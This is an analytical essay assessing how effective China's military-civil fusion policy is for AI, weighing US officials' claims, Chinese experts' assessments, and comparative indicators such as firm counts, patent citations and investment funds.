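# How Effective Is China's Military-Civil Fusion for AI?

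## What military-civil fusion is and what is in dispute

Military-civil fusion (MCF; in Chinese, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese government's policy of joining the civilian economy and universities to the defence sector, so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, made it a national strategy in 2015. Other governments also want their armed forces to share technology, factories and staff with commercial industry, which is generally called civil-military integration (CMI). The Chinese version is unusually contested. Senior US officials have described it as a working system that gives any technology in China to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Many researchers see it as an unfinished attempt to fix a defence industry that developed in isolation from the rest of the economy.

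### Opening a closed industry

The isolation dates from the early People's Republic. According to Tai Ming Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025), China was on a permanent war footing between 1949 and the early 1980s, devoted much of its industry to military production and pursued economic self-sufficiency. Government ministries oversaw the arms factories. Today state-owned enterprises (SOEs), mostly large conglomerates, dominate Chinese arms production. In War on the Rocks in January 2026, Liao and Arostegui called these conglomerates opaque and judged that the divide between military and civilian actors had survived a decade of reform.

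Each generation of party leaders has had its own slogan for bridging that divide. In *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, Alex Stone (2021) traced these slogans back to Mao Zedong in the 1940s. Under Deng Xiaoping the preferred slogan was *junmin jiehe*, "combining" the military and the civilian, which mainly meant that arms makers should produce civilian goods. In 1978 Deng told the defence industries to devote at least half their capacity to such goods, and two-thirds once automation had spread. Civilian sales were meant to help fund weapons research, and some defence research academies lost two-thirds of their state research funding for 1985.

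Jiang Zemin, China's leader in the 1990s, shifted the emphasis toward the civilian economy, which would meet more of the army's needs as it grew richer and more inventive. His phrase for this, *yu jun yu min*, translates roughly as locating military potential in civilian capabilities. Specialists call the military's adoption of civilian technology spin-on, as opposed to spin-off, in which civilian industry adopts military technology.

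The word "fusion" came into use under Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, who in 2007 urged the country to pursue MCF "with Chinese characteristics". Chinese theorists attach importance to the change from "combining" to "fusion". Stone quotes Xiang Qiao, a manager at the state aero-engine company, who likened combining to bolting parts together and fusion to a chemical reaction, whose force can be far greater than the sum of what went in. The analogy is not much help as a definition, but it does convey the ambition, which had by then spread from the arms factories to education, infrastructure, logistics and emergency management.

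Xi raised the policy's status and built institutions to carry it out. In March 2015 he called for deep implementation of the "MCF development strategy", and the five-year plan issued a year later had a subsection on it. In January 2017 he set up a central commission to guide the work, which he chaired. Provinces created their own commissions, each with an office to handle daily business. Officials also designated "demonstration bases", clusters where firms and institutes in strategic industries could share resources.

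The 2016 plan singled out the sea, space and cyberspace for major projects, but not AI, which soon became hard to leave out. Jiang Luming, a Chinese strategist of the policy whom Stone cites, lists AI among the emerging fields that the civilian side brings to the fusion. State shipyards build the navy's submarines, but much of the expertise needed to write software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is in internet companies and university departments. AI is therefore a likely place for the policy to work, if it works anywhere. In *Civil-Military Fusion*, Lorand Laskai pointed to Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as civilian companies that were closing the gap with American rivals in research spending, but he treated the conversion of that strength into military power as a separate matter. Elsa Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US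 congressional commission, thought that MCF "may be especially impactful" in new domains and in technologies such as robotics and AI.

### The American claim

Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, made the strong case in a July 2018 speech at Los Alamos, *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy*. Countries export sensitive items because the buyer promises to keep them in civilian use, and because the buyer's laws and institutions give that promise some weight. Ford called these safeguards barriers and argued that China's leak by design. If a technology is in any way accessible to China and officials there think it useful to the military, he said, the military will get it "pretty much no matter what". In a later speech, *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy*, he again argued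 that whatever falls into the hands of anyone under Chinese jurisdiction "can and will be diverted" if the PLA or the security services want it.

Taken literally, this claim is about access. Ford did not assert that PLA officers know of every useful civilian invention, or that they can buy it promptly and make it work in a weapon. His worked example in 2018 was civil nuclear power, where the worry is that a foreign design or material will pass from a power company to a weapons programme. AI differs because, even after the military obtains a system, it usually has to supply data, fit the system to its equipment and keep it updated.

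Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further and said the sharing was legally required. In an October 2019 lecture on US-China affairs, Pence said that "law and presidential fiat" oblige companies in China, whether private, state-owned or foreign, to share their technologies with the Chinese military. Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". Their claim depends on what Chinese law requires, whereas Ford's could be true without such a law, since informal pressure might have the same effect.

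The United States then imposed restrictions. A few months after Ford's first speech, the Department of Energy refused licences to export civilian nuclear technology to China General Nuclear Power Group, a state-owned company. In May 2020 President Donald Trump issued a proclamation suspending the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers, including those connected to entities taking part in MCF. An executive order that November restricted American investment in companies that support the PLA, citing MCF as one reason. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), which Kania and Laskai wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that officials used the concept to justify a broad range of policies.

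The reach of the visa ban depends on who counts as a participant. If every firm and university in China is legally required to take part, as Pence and Pompeo said, a ban on people connected to participants has no obvious limit. *Beyond Fusion* (Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata, 2024) instead describes the ban as aimed at a very narrow set of applicants with known ties to the Chinese military. Tobin served on the National Security Council under Trump and Joe Biden, and one of the three co-wrote the Trump administration's 2020 China strategy.

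The Biden administration spoke of MCF less but kept the measures, and in 2022 it added controls on the advanced chips that AI requires. According to Tobin and colleagues, these controls came soon after American semiconductor technology was found in a supercomputer that served the PLA's hypersonic missile programme. The case supports Ford's claim about access, but it involved a particular machine with a known military purpose and does not establish that civilian AI in general also reaches the military.

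### A policy without its name

Chinese officials heard all this and stopped using the phrase. Ryan Martinson, a specialist in Chinese maritime strategy, set out the chronology in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article for The Diplomat. Xi seems to have last spoken of MCF in public in 2019. The government's annual work report included the subject every year from 2014 to 2019, then dropped it. Neither the five-year plan outline of March 2021 nor the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, issued on 13 March 2026 and covering the years to 2030, mentions it. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reported that listed firms had also begun to obscure the name of a state investment fund that backs dual-use technology, meaning products with both civilian and military uses.

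Martinson argues that the party hid the policy rather than dropping it. His best evidence is institutional. The party charter, as revised in 2022, still lists MCF among seven strategies the party has pledged to carry out. Public references to the central commission's office continued until at least 2022. The provincial offices in Shandong and Hainan were still operating in 2025, and Fujian's government website still lists one. He also found an appendix to Guangdong's 2021 plan that announces a separate, unpublished provincial plan for the "deep development of MCF". From this he infers that a secret national plan almost certainly exists, which is plausible but rests on one line in an appendix.

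Martinson also cites cases of relabelling. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy's submarine academy founded a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF", whose members have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. The laboratory now has a bland name that refers to applied marine science, but Martinson argues that it does the same work.

The evidence is good enough to rule out the idea that Xi abandoned the policy, but it is much weaker as evidence of results. An office can stay open for years without achieving anything, and Martinson's examples of continuing work concern the sea, not AI. He also argues more broadly that the absence of a term from an official document proves little, and the same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from its presence.

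"Hidden" may even be too strong in one respect, because the published five-year plan makes clear, without using the term MCF, that China's leaders want civilian technology in the armed forces. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) devotes chapter 56 to this subject. Its Chinese text includes both *junmin* and *ronghe*, but never side by side as in the old phrase. The chapter calls for a "green channel" by which frontier civilian technology can enter military use, for common military and civilian standards, and for shared facilities and equipment. The preceding chapter, in EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan 2026 2030*, orders the country to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces".

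Chapter 56 takes its title from the phrase that has largely replaced MCF in official use, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Cheung shortens it to national strategic integration and regards it as the governing framework now. It is broader than MCF and aims to tie together the most strategic parts of the economy, the technology base, the military and the security system. By his account, Xi first discussed the idea publicly in March 2023, but the phrase had already appeared alongside MCF in Xi's report to the party congress of October 2017. A month after that report, party theorists explained that building such a system was the end goal of fusion. A PLA scholar whom Cheung cites says the system is designed and supervised by the same central commission that Xi has headed since 2017. This suggests that MCF is continuing as part of a broader framework. Cheung acknowledges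 that the arrangement is a "black box", still in its infancy, and offers his account of who runs it as the most likely one.

The new plan can also be read as less alarming. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), K. Tristan Tang, an analyst of the Chinese military, notes that the green channel for civilian technology appears for the first time in a five-year plan of the Xi era, and takes it as a sign of trouble. A fast track would be unnecessary if the ordinary process worked well. Tang writes that civilian firms remain shut out of much of the defence supply chain, and that officials were still adjusting the certification these suppliers need in 2025. Tang nevertheless expects the PLA to become considerably stronger if officials carry out the plan in full.

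### Four questions inside "effective"

Whether MCF is effective for AI depends on what "effective" means, and people on both sides of the argument shift between several meanings. A policy can be active, well staffed and a high priority for the country's leader and still not achieve its goals.

One meaning is participation, or whether civilian organisations supply the military at all. A private company that sells image-recognition software to a PLA drone unit counts. Contracts can settle this question more or less directly, but a sale is weak evidence of anything more, because armies everywhere buy from private firms.

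Integration is a matter of degree, so judging it requires a comparison. The test is whether Chinese AI laboratories share more researchers, computing power and money with the PLA than American laboratories do with the Pentagon. A country could have thousands of participating firms and still be poorly integrated by this standard if each sale to the military is small and the big state-owned enterprises keep the important programmes to themselves.

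Attribution, or whether the policy caused the observed results, is the hardest of the four questions to answer, and it is where the case for success is most open to challenge. The image-recognition company may have won its contract through an MCF office, or the drone unit may have needed the software and would have bought it under any policy. Tobin and colleagues argue that MCF has worked, and their leading examples are BeiDou, the Chinese satellite navigation system, and shipbuilding. Both are formidable, but BeiDou emerged as a military system in the 2000s, and they measure the rise of the shipyards from 1999, when China built 5 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Much of what they credit to fusion was under way well before Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. The effort to join the two sectors is far older than the label, but counting that earlier effort as part of the policy makes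 it difficult to define a China without the policy for comparison.

Military effect, meaning whether the policy makes the armed forces more capable, matters most to a defence planner. In AI, one example would be drones that find targets faster or more reliably in the field with the purchased software than without it. Neither Ford's claim about access nor a count of contracts shows such an effect. Even Tobin and colleagues, who regard the policy as a success overall, were more guarded about AI. In August 2024, they named the American lead in AI and China's worsening economy as the two main obstacles to the strategy's further progress.

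## Policy documents and Chinese experts' own assessments

In much of the early research on MCF, foreign researchers analyze what Chinese officials, officers and academics write about it. These texts are a good guide to what the policy's planners want, and they often describe frankly what frustrates them. They are much less useful for judging military effect, because a PLA engineer who knows how well a targeting system performs in trials is unlikely to publish the results.

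### What the planners want

Greg Levesque and Mark Stokes wrote one of the earlier American studies, *Blurred Lines*, in December 2016 for Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm. It examines MCF together with the overseas expansion of China's defence industry, which Chinese officials call "going out". Aviation shows how the two connect. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned conglomerate, makes essentially all of China's domestic military planes, drones and helicopters, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), and many civilian aircraft as well. The Wire China's *The PLA's Unlikely Wingman* (2020) describes a string of AVIC's US acquisitions, including Cirrus Aircraft, a maker of private planes in Duluth, Minnesota, for which AVIC paid $210 million in June 2011.

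Some people see those purchases as a grave mistake that let the PLA modernise quickly, while others see them as a source of money when American towns needed it. The Wire China suggested that both views may be partly right. The deals fit Ford's account of access, since an ordinary sale gave AVIC, the group that builds China's fighters, a foreign company's know-how. But AVIC was already a military supplier, so its purchase of Cirrus didn't remove a barrier between civilian and military industry. The sale also came four years before Xi made MCF a national strategy.

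Whether such a deal counts as fusion depends on the definition. Trump's 2020 proclamation on student visas treated MCF as action to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. In their CNAS brief of January 2021, Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general and misses the policy's main purpose, which is to connect China's own commercial economy to its defence sector. The choice of definition can reverse a judgement about whether MCF is working. Under the proclamation's definition, a stolen American chip design would be a success for MCF even if no Chinese AI start-up ever sold anything to the army, while a start-up that sold the PLA software it had written itself would not count.

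The domestic purpose is prominent in Levesque's later work. Levesque (2019), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained that Chinese leaders think the world has entered a fast-moving technological revolution, marked in part by "intelligentisation", roughly the spread of AI through the economy and warfare. They want to close the gap in science and technology with more advanced economies. Later that year, Levesque's *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) called the effort a "great gamble" because the party was trying out ideas at odds with its tradition of central planning. In a remark quoted by War on the Rocks, he observed that nearly every provincial and municipal government had formed an MCF committee under party officials and issued a plan. Kania and Laskai nevertheless found the local initiatives inconsistent, despite attempts to standardise them.

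*China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, by Alex Stone and Peter Wood, uses Chinese strategists' writings to explain the reasoning behind military-civil fusion. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, published it in June 2020. The strategists start from the "confrontation of systems", an idea common in PLA writing. It treats war as a contest between whole networks of sensors, weapons, communications and command, so a side with better aircraft can still lose if the network around them fails. The strategists then apply this idea to whole countries. They argue that industry, science and infrastructure all support the system that fights, so a country that keeps its civilian and military sectors apart fights with only part of its resources.

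The strategists' goal is "deep fusion", in which the military and civilian sectors routinely plan and build together instead of cooperating one project at a time. Official commentary that Kania and Laskai cite described China as in transition from "initial" to "deep" fusion. These stages are hard to check because nothing observable happens when a region or industry moves from one to the next. The strategists' hopes for civilian AI, which Stone and Wood also record, are evidence of demand for it. Stone and Wood set out to explain the strategy, not to measure its results, so their study is a poor basis for claiming that the strategy has worked or failed.

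Richard Bitzinger, who was writing about reform of China's arms industry as early as 2007, treats MCF as more ambitious than earlier attempts at integration (Bitzinger 2021). According to the introduction to the *Asia Policy* roundtable that includes his essay, results may not show in the short run. That is a good reason not to read too much into the disappointments of the policy's first five years.

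### What goes wrong

Kania and Laskai wrote their brief to correct four "myths" they had encountered in Washington: that MCF began with Xi, that it gives China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage, that Chinese law obliges companies to take part, and that nearly every company already does. They relied heavily on Chinese sources to rebut them.

Kania and Laskai note that the policy predates Xi and made limited progress under his predecessors. In the 1990s and 2000s, private companies struggled to raise the capital or build the capabilities that defence work required, and the PLA mostly kept buying from its usual suppliers. Corruption and familiarity appear to have kept some senior officers loyal to the state conglomerates, even where a private firm may have had a better product. Xi has gone after corrupt officers, but Kania and Laskai judge that he has essentially given up on reforming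 the conglomerates. He has settled for "mixed ownership", which brings private investors into state companies. Kania and Laskai consider this a cosmetic fix for a structural problem.

The Chinese strategists in Stone and Wood's study identify similar obstacles. Vested interests resist the change, and Party control conflicts with market incentives. The second problem is acute in AI because the Party wants to decide what gets built and keep it secret, while many of the engineers it hopes to enlist work for companies that depend on sales to the public and sometimes on foreign funding.

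Licensing is the most concrete complaint. A private company that wants to develop or produce advanced weapons needs a special certificate and must meet secrecy requirements. Kania and Laskai report that the necessary licences can cost as much as 1 million yuan (about $141,000 at the time) and take several years to obtain. If a small firm makes software that recognises vehicles in video, the software may be obsolete by the time the firm is licensed, while a civilian customer such as a car-park operator would have bought it in the first year. According to Kania and Laskai, few high-tech firms outside the traditional defence industry have found the incentives good enough.

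Kania and Laskai were more tentative about the supposed Chinese advantage. They thought it was too soon to judge, and conceded that a state able to direct investment over decades may have a structural advantage. They saw some successes in commercial drones, robotics, launch vehicles and very small satellites. The Chinese government had also announced large investment funds for MCF, though the returns were too opaque to assess. They weighed this against the American record, which includes the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft.

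Chinese experts, who also apply the term *junmin ronghe* to the United States, seem to agree that it has the highest level of fusion of any country. Kania argued in a 2019 Strategy Bridge article, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, that MCF is partly an attempt to replicate American strengths. The PLA has, for example, copied the format of the prize contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The PLA's science and technology commission also set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen, whose mission is apparently similar to that of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies. One of the group's early projects concerned exoskeletons.

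The people who run China's system are studying America's for methods to adopt, which counts against the American claim that China's system works. China could still copy those methods and use them well. Kania and Laskai doubt that it will, because Chinese officials would struggle to assure companies that neither officials nor a state-owned competitor will take their technology. American companies can work with their government without much fear of this.

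### Which companies take part

Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. Kania and Laskai call this marginal progress and use it as their main evidence against the belief that nearly all companies take part.

If the figure is roughly right, it disproves that belief, but it is a weaker measure of failure. If the number of high-tech firms grew over the decade, a doubled share means the number doing defence work more than doubled. An army also doesn't need most of a country's technology companies, many of which make games or payment apps. Two percent could be plenty if it included the best AI laboratories, but very little if it consisted of firms that supply cables.

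Licence counts suggest similarly slow growth from a low base. At the start of 2016, about 1,000 private companies held the certificate for weapons research and production, only 300 more than in 2010. Statistics from 2016 also record a 127 percent increase in private companies obtaining it, and Kania and Laskai say the actual rate of growth is unclear. About 2,300 private companies held a separate qualification for equipment manufacturers by late 2018. Some companies surely hold both, so the totals cannot be added together, and much military work requires neither.

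Universities are more involved than firms. Several hundred of them take military money, teach military students, do defence research or have set up laboratories for it. The best known are the Seven Sons of National Defence, which have long had close ties to the defence industry. Tsinghua University in Beijing is not one of them, but it also does classified research and has laboratories that support military work on AI. Because AI depends so much on trained researchers, universities' work for the military may matter more than the share of firms with a defence contract.

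Kania and Laskai's corporate examples in AI suggest links between Chinese companies and the military, but the evidence is thin. Baidu, the search company, opened a joint laboratory in January 2018 with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, reportedly to apply AI to command and control. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek also helped organise a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, under the direction of the PLA's equipment department. In Tianjin, an AI innovation centre for MCF works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and signed a cooperation agreement in 2019 with SubBlue, a maker of undersea robots. These cases show that Chinese AI companies are not cleanly separated from the military. But opening a laboratory or signing an agreement only starts a project, and none of the examples includes a system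 that the PLA put into service.

The rules also kept out some of the companies the PLA might most want. As of 2021, firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the licences they needed to take part fully. Having a Chinese owner with a foreign spouse also disqualified a company. These restrictions were a serious obstacle in AI because many leading firms had raised money abroad. Officials could make exceptions, and a company could change its ownership. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity firm, left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently in part to qualify for national security work. Baidu's laboratory with CETC suggests that a company whose foreign ownership rules out a full licence can still contribute to research through a licensed state partner.

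### Whether Chinese law compels them

Pence and Pompeo said that the law requires Chinese companies to share their technology with the military. The investor Peter Thiel made a similar claim in 2019, citing an amendment to China's constitution. Kania and Laskai found that the amendment, made in October 2017, was actually to the Communist Party's charter. The charter binds only party members, and the amendment merely lists MCF among the strategies they should carry out.

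They found no statute that makes participation compulsory. Chinese experts complain that MCF has too little legal standing, because PLA rules do not bind people outside the PLA. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put an MCF promotion law on its agenda in March 2012. A draft MCF development law existed by the autumn of 2018, but it made little headway in 2019 and 2020. Officials were still experimenting with basic matters such as intellectual property and technology transfer between defence and commercial firms. This was the situation in January 2021. Later legislation could change it, but would not make what Pence and Pompeo said in 2019 and 2020 true at the time.

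General security laws give the American claim somewhat better support. Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law obliges citizens, enterprises and other organisations to safeguard national security, and Article 77 requires them to assist. The 1997 National Defence Law provides for legal consequences for anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations". An official could stretch such wording to cover a demand for a company's image-recognition software. Kania and Laskai accept this but argue that the provisions do not clearly require companies to meet such a demand and have done little in practice to bring companies and the army together.

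More important, the state does not need a statute to compel companies to help. Kania and Laskai acknowledge that if the military wants a particular technology badly enough, officials can force a company to hand it over, and the company has little hope of redress in court. Emily Weinstein puts more weight on this power in *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* (2021). They disagree more about how much the power can achieve than about whether it exists. Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law, but Ford's narrower claim that the military can get what it wants still holds.

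Kania and Laskai argue that coercion achieves little, partly because companies stall. When internet regulators asked Didi, the ride-hailing company, for user data, it handed over paper printouts, which were much harder to use than digital files. Alibaba and Tencent at first refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring programme. Both examples involve civilian regulators seeking data, however, and a company might be more careful with a request from the army. Kania and Laskai also acknowledge that Xi has tightened the Party's control over private firms, through party committees inside them and loans that depend on serving party goals.

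Their other reason is that modern weapons have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers. The American F-35 fighter has nearly 1,900 suppliers, and no government can run such a network by threats. The argument is strong for aircraft but weaker for AI, because a trained model is a set of files that a company could hand over in an afternoon, and the army can use openly released software without permission. Coercion becomes less useful afterwards, when the army needs the engineers who built the model to adapt it to a particular drone and fix it when it fails. People do this work badly under duress, and officials who do not understand the software may not notice that the work is bad.

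### How far to trust the complaints

Chinese experts' assessments are valuable because the experts know the system and have little obvious reason to embarrass it. But they do have reasons to dwell on its problems. Someone who wants easier licences, a new law or a bigger budget has to persuade superiors that the current arrangements are failing. A procurement officer may blame the state conglomerates and a private company's manager the licensing office, each exaggerating a real obstacle. Foreign researchers who collect these experts' articles will find many accounts of failure, partly because people have less to ask for when things are going well.

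Other writers have an incentive to overstate progress. Kania and Laskai suggest that local officials may use MCF as branding, with little real activity behind it, and cite evidence that some investment funds claim more money than they have raised. Averaging the boasts and the complaints would not produce a reliable estimate, since nobody knows the size of either bias. Most of the candid writing also dates from before the term MCF disappeared from official speech, so it describes the policy's first few years better than its present state.

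Chinese state media often report that 85 percent of the US military's core technology comes from the private sector, and that 80 percent of the firms supplying it also sell commercially. These figures are not comparable to China's 2 percent because they measure different things. The 80 percent is a share of military suppliers, while the 2 percent is a share of private high-tech firms, so a country could score high on one and low on the other.

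## Comparing China with the United States by measurable indicators

A fair comparison has to count the same thing in both countries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attempted one in a 2025 paper on civil-military integration in China and the United States, which was still under review in February 2026. He found that the United States scored nearly three times as high as China. If MCF worked as Pence and Pompeo described it, China should have scored much higher than the United States. The result depends a good deal on what Ding chose to count.

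### Choosing a measure

Ding rejects the simplest measure of integration, the share of civilian goods in arms makers' sales. A missile plant can start making refrigerators without exchanging engineers or inventions with civilian companies. In 1971 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that 42 percent of the defence industry's output was for civilian use. By that measure the Soviet economy was highly integrated, but secrecy kept its military factories apart from civilian industry, and little of their technology got out.

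Some Chinese officials still use statistics of this kind. In 2015 the party secretary of Mianyang, a city in Sichuan where China designs its nuclear weapons, claimed a "degree of MCF" of 70 percent. According to Cheung and Hagt (2020), in *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration*, this figure was the output of the city's science and technology park divided by that of the whole city. Much of the park's output consisted of low-tech civilian goods from defence companies, and they rate the real level of integration in Mianyang as low.

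Ding instead looks at four channels through which the two sectors can share resources: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. He scores the countries from 1 to 4 and weights the channels equally. The largest possible gap on this scale is four to one, and a gap of nearly three to one means that China's average is at most about 1.5.

The countries' ranking is more meaningful than the ratio between their scores. If the United States averaged 3.5 and China 1.25, the ratio would be 2.8. Shifting the scale down one point, to run from 0 to 3, would make the scores 2.5 and 0.25 and raise the ratio to ten, with no change in either country. Weighting the indicators equally is also a choice, and someone interested in AI might care much more about the movement of researchers than about shared factories.

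### Firms, bids and graduates

Ding counts about 22,000 firms with defence licences among China's 27 million private firms, or about 8 in every 10,000. The American figure is nearly 60,000 out of 6 million, or about 100 in every 10,000, roughly twelve times China's share.

Much of this gap comes from the denominators, since the United States has less than three times as many participants as China. Six million is roughly the number of American firms with employees. Including businesses without employees raises the American total to more than 30 million and lowers the American share to about 0.2 percent, a little over twice China's. Some of China's 27 million companies surely have no employees either, so the fairest comparison probably falls between these two.

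The numerators don't match well either. A Chinese licence permits a firm to do defence work but doesn't show that it has any, while many American firms sell to the Pentagon without needing a comparable licence. Cheung and Hagt cite a much lower Chinese count, from a PLA report that almost 10,000 firms had entered defence work by the end of 2017. The Chinese experts' estimate of 2 percent covers only high-tech firms.

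"Private" also differs from "civilian". The American defence industry is largely private, so a count of private firms there includes companies that have always made weapons. A similar count in China leaves out civilian companies owned by the state. Cheung and Hagt cite official Chinese figures in which civilian enterprises made up two-thirds of those approved for defence work, but only a third of these were private. If a state-owned telecoms operator sold cloud computing to the PLA, civilian technology would reach the military, but the operator would not appear in Ding's count of private firms.

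These totals don't measure how important the work is. Cheung and Hagt found that private firms mostly supplied components three or four tiers below the company that assembles the weapon. They suggest a more demanding test of whether a private Chinese company ever becomes the lead integrator, the firm that combines the components and software into a finished system. That would mean the state conglomerates had given up some of their most valuable work.

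Competition for contracts is another of Ding's indicators. In the early 2010s only 25 percent of Chinese defence projects went through competitive bidding, which left outsiders little chance to displace an established supplier. Xi had not yet made MCF a national strategy, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the policy's success. Kania and Laskai report efforts from 2015 to create public procurement platforms and open up bidding. For AI, the 2023 and 2024 contracts that McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* are a much better guide.

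Defence SOEs recruit graduates from a narrow group of universities. The Seven Sons of National Defence supply 75 percent of the graduates who join these conglomerates, though this does not mean that three-quarters of the Seven Sons' students go into the arms industry.

This is fairly persuasive evidence of a closed labour market. It is weaker evidence that the conglomerates lack talent, since the Seven Sons train good engineers and also do civilian research. It also does not capture cooperation that involves no hiring. For example, a Tsinghua professor can work on a military AI project without leaving the university, and a software company can lend its engineers to a state contractor.

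### What patents cite

Ding draws on Raymond Wang's study *Guns and butter* in the Journal of Strategic Studies for technology and know-how. Wang collected 116,097 active defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022 and traced their links to civilian patents. Wang treats a defence patent citing an earlier civilian one as a sign that civilian knowledge has reached the defence sector (spin-on), and a later civilian patent citing a defence patent as a sign of the reverse (spin-off). Wang counts only links within the same country.

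Ding reports that spin-on averages about 2.9 citations in China and 9.3 in the United States, while spin-off averages about 1.8 and 2.6. The American figure is therefore more than three times China's for spin-on, but less than one and a half times China's for spin-off. Spin-on matters more for AI because the PLA hopes to draw on civilian companies.

This is probably the best of the indicators, because it tracks the same kind of event in both countries and doesn't depend on what officials say about their own policy. Wang calls the measure noisy but finds that it captures processes that look like spillover. He concludes that China can generate knowledge flows on a large scale but inefficiently, and that the idea of an "authoritarian advantage" needs qualifying. If current trends continue, he expects the United States to keep a lasting lead, especially in its defence sector's ability to draw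 on advanced civilian technology.

Part of the gap may still come from patent practice. American applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about, and American patents tend to cite more than Chinese ones do. Comparing how often civilian patents in each country cite other civilian patents would help separate this effect from barriers between the sectors. If American patents of every kind contain three times as many citations as Chinese ones, a threefold gap in spin-on is weak evidence of such barriers. Patent data also leave out secret military inventions, and a company that adapts an AI model for the army may never patent the result.

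Wang counts only domestic links, which suits a study of whether a country's own sectors cooperate but leaves out the foreign technology that worried Ford. This omission is large in AI. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on frontier US technology, while American patents rely much less on Chinese work. If a Chinese defence laboratory built directly on an American civilian invention, it would gain a useful technology but add nothing to China's spin-on score.

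### The investment funds

Finance shows most clearly how much a comparison can depend on an assumption. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 MCF investment funds set up since 2015, with over $68.5 billion in anticipated funding spread over several years. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had a budget of $44 million in 2019, so China seems to be far ahead.

Kania and Laskai warn against that comparison. Most Chinese government investment funds have to raise about two-thirds of their money from non-government sources, and officials often announce what they plan to raise rather than what they have. Some of the money may also go straight back to the state-owned defence industry.

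Cheung and Hagt give a lower total for late 2018, more than RMB 260 billion (about $40 billion), and describe similar problems. Among government investment funds generally, many missed their targets and many sat uninvested because private money never arrived. Local governments set up most of the MCF funds and tend to restrict investment to their own area, even where there are few suitable projects. Officials run many of the funds themselves and favour mature companies over the start-ups the funds were meant to help.

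Ding tries to put a number on all this. He starts from $17.5 billion raised per year and reduces it in three steps, keeping an assumed 25 percent each time:

$17.5 billion × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = about $270 million

He rounds this to $250 million and compares it with $4 billion a year from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US government agencies fund research at small companies. On these figures the United States spends 16 times as much. But because the three shares multiply, a modest change in them has a large effect on the answer:

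| Share kept at each step | Left from $17.5 billion |
|---|---|
| 25 percent (Ding's assumption) | $270 million |
| 40 percent | $1.1 billion |
| 50 percent | $2.2 billion |
| 61 percent | $4.0 billion |
| 75 percent | $7.4 billion |

Doubling each share to 50 percent multiplies the result by eight, but the United States stays ahead. The countries are equal when each share is about 61 percent. The calculation also assumes that each step removes three-quarters of the money left by the previous step. If the problems overlap, so that the same well-run quarter passes all three tests, about $4.4 billion remains and China is slightly ahead.

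The American figure also needs adjusting, because the Defense Department accounts for only about half of the small-business programme. Counting only military money would bring the figure nearer to $2 billion, and the countries would draw level at just under 50 percent. However, the programme is only one of many ways American money reaches companies with military uses. The type of funding also differs, since the programme awards grants and contracts, while the Chinese funds buy stakes in companies to earn a return.

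Ding is right that $17.5 billion is a poor measure of useful investment, and both Kania and Laskai and Cheung and Hagt give good reasons to discount it steeply. But they don't provide the three 25 percent shares. An American lead looks likely, but its size depends mostly on the assumptions.

### Old figures, and none about AI

Much of the Chinese data predates the policy's main push. The bidding figure comes from before 2015, and the patent data starts in 2012, three years before MCF became a national strategy and five years before Xi set up the central commission. A single average for 2012 to 2022 can't show whether spin-on rose towards the end. Newer figures are hard to find, perhaps partly because officials stopped talking about MCF, a change Martinson documented. The political setting has also changed. Cheung describes a militarisation of Chinese politics that gathered pace in the early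 2020s, with defence industry leaders entering the Politburo and key ministries.

None of the indicators is specific to AI, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The averages include shipbuilding and missiles, where the state conglomerates already have most of the expertise they need and so have less reason to work with civilian companies. They have more reason to in AI, so integration there might be better than average. But the AI companies with the most to offer also have profitable civilian customers and, in many cases, foreign investors, which may make them less willing to do military work.

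Geography also complicates fusion. Shenzhen is home to Huawei and Tencent, but Cheung and Hagt note that it has no major defence enterprises or defence research institutes. They found little evidence there of more than component supply and one-off contributions of technology. Beijing has almost everything fusion requires, including top universities, technology companies and defence institutes, yet the spread of technology between the civilian and defence sectors there had improved only marginally in a decade.

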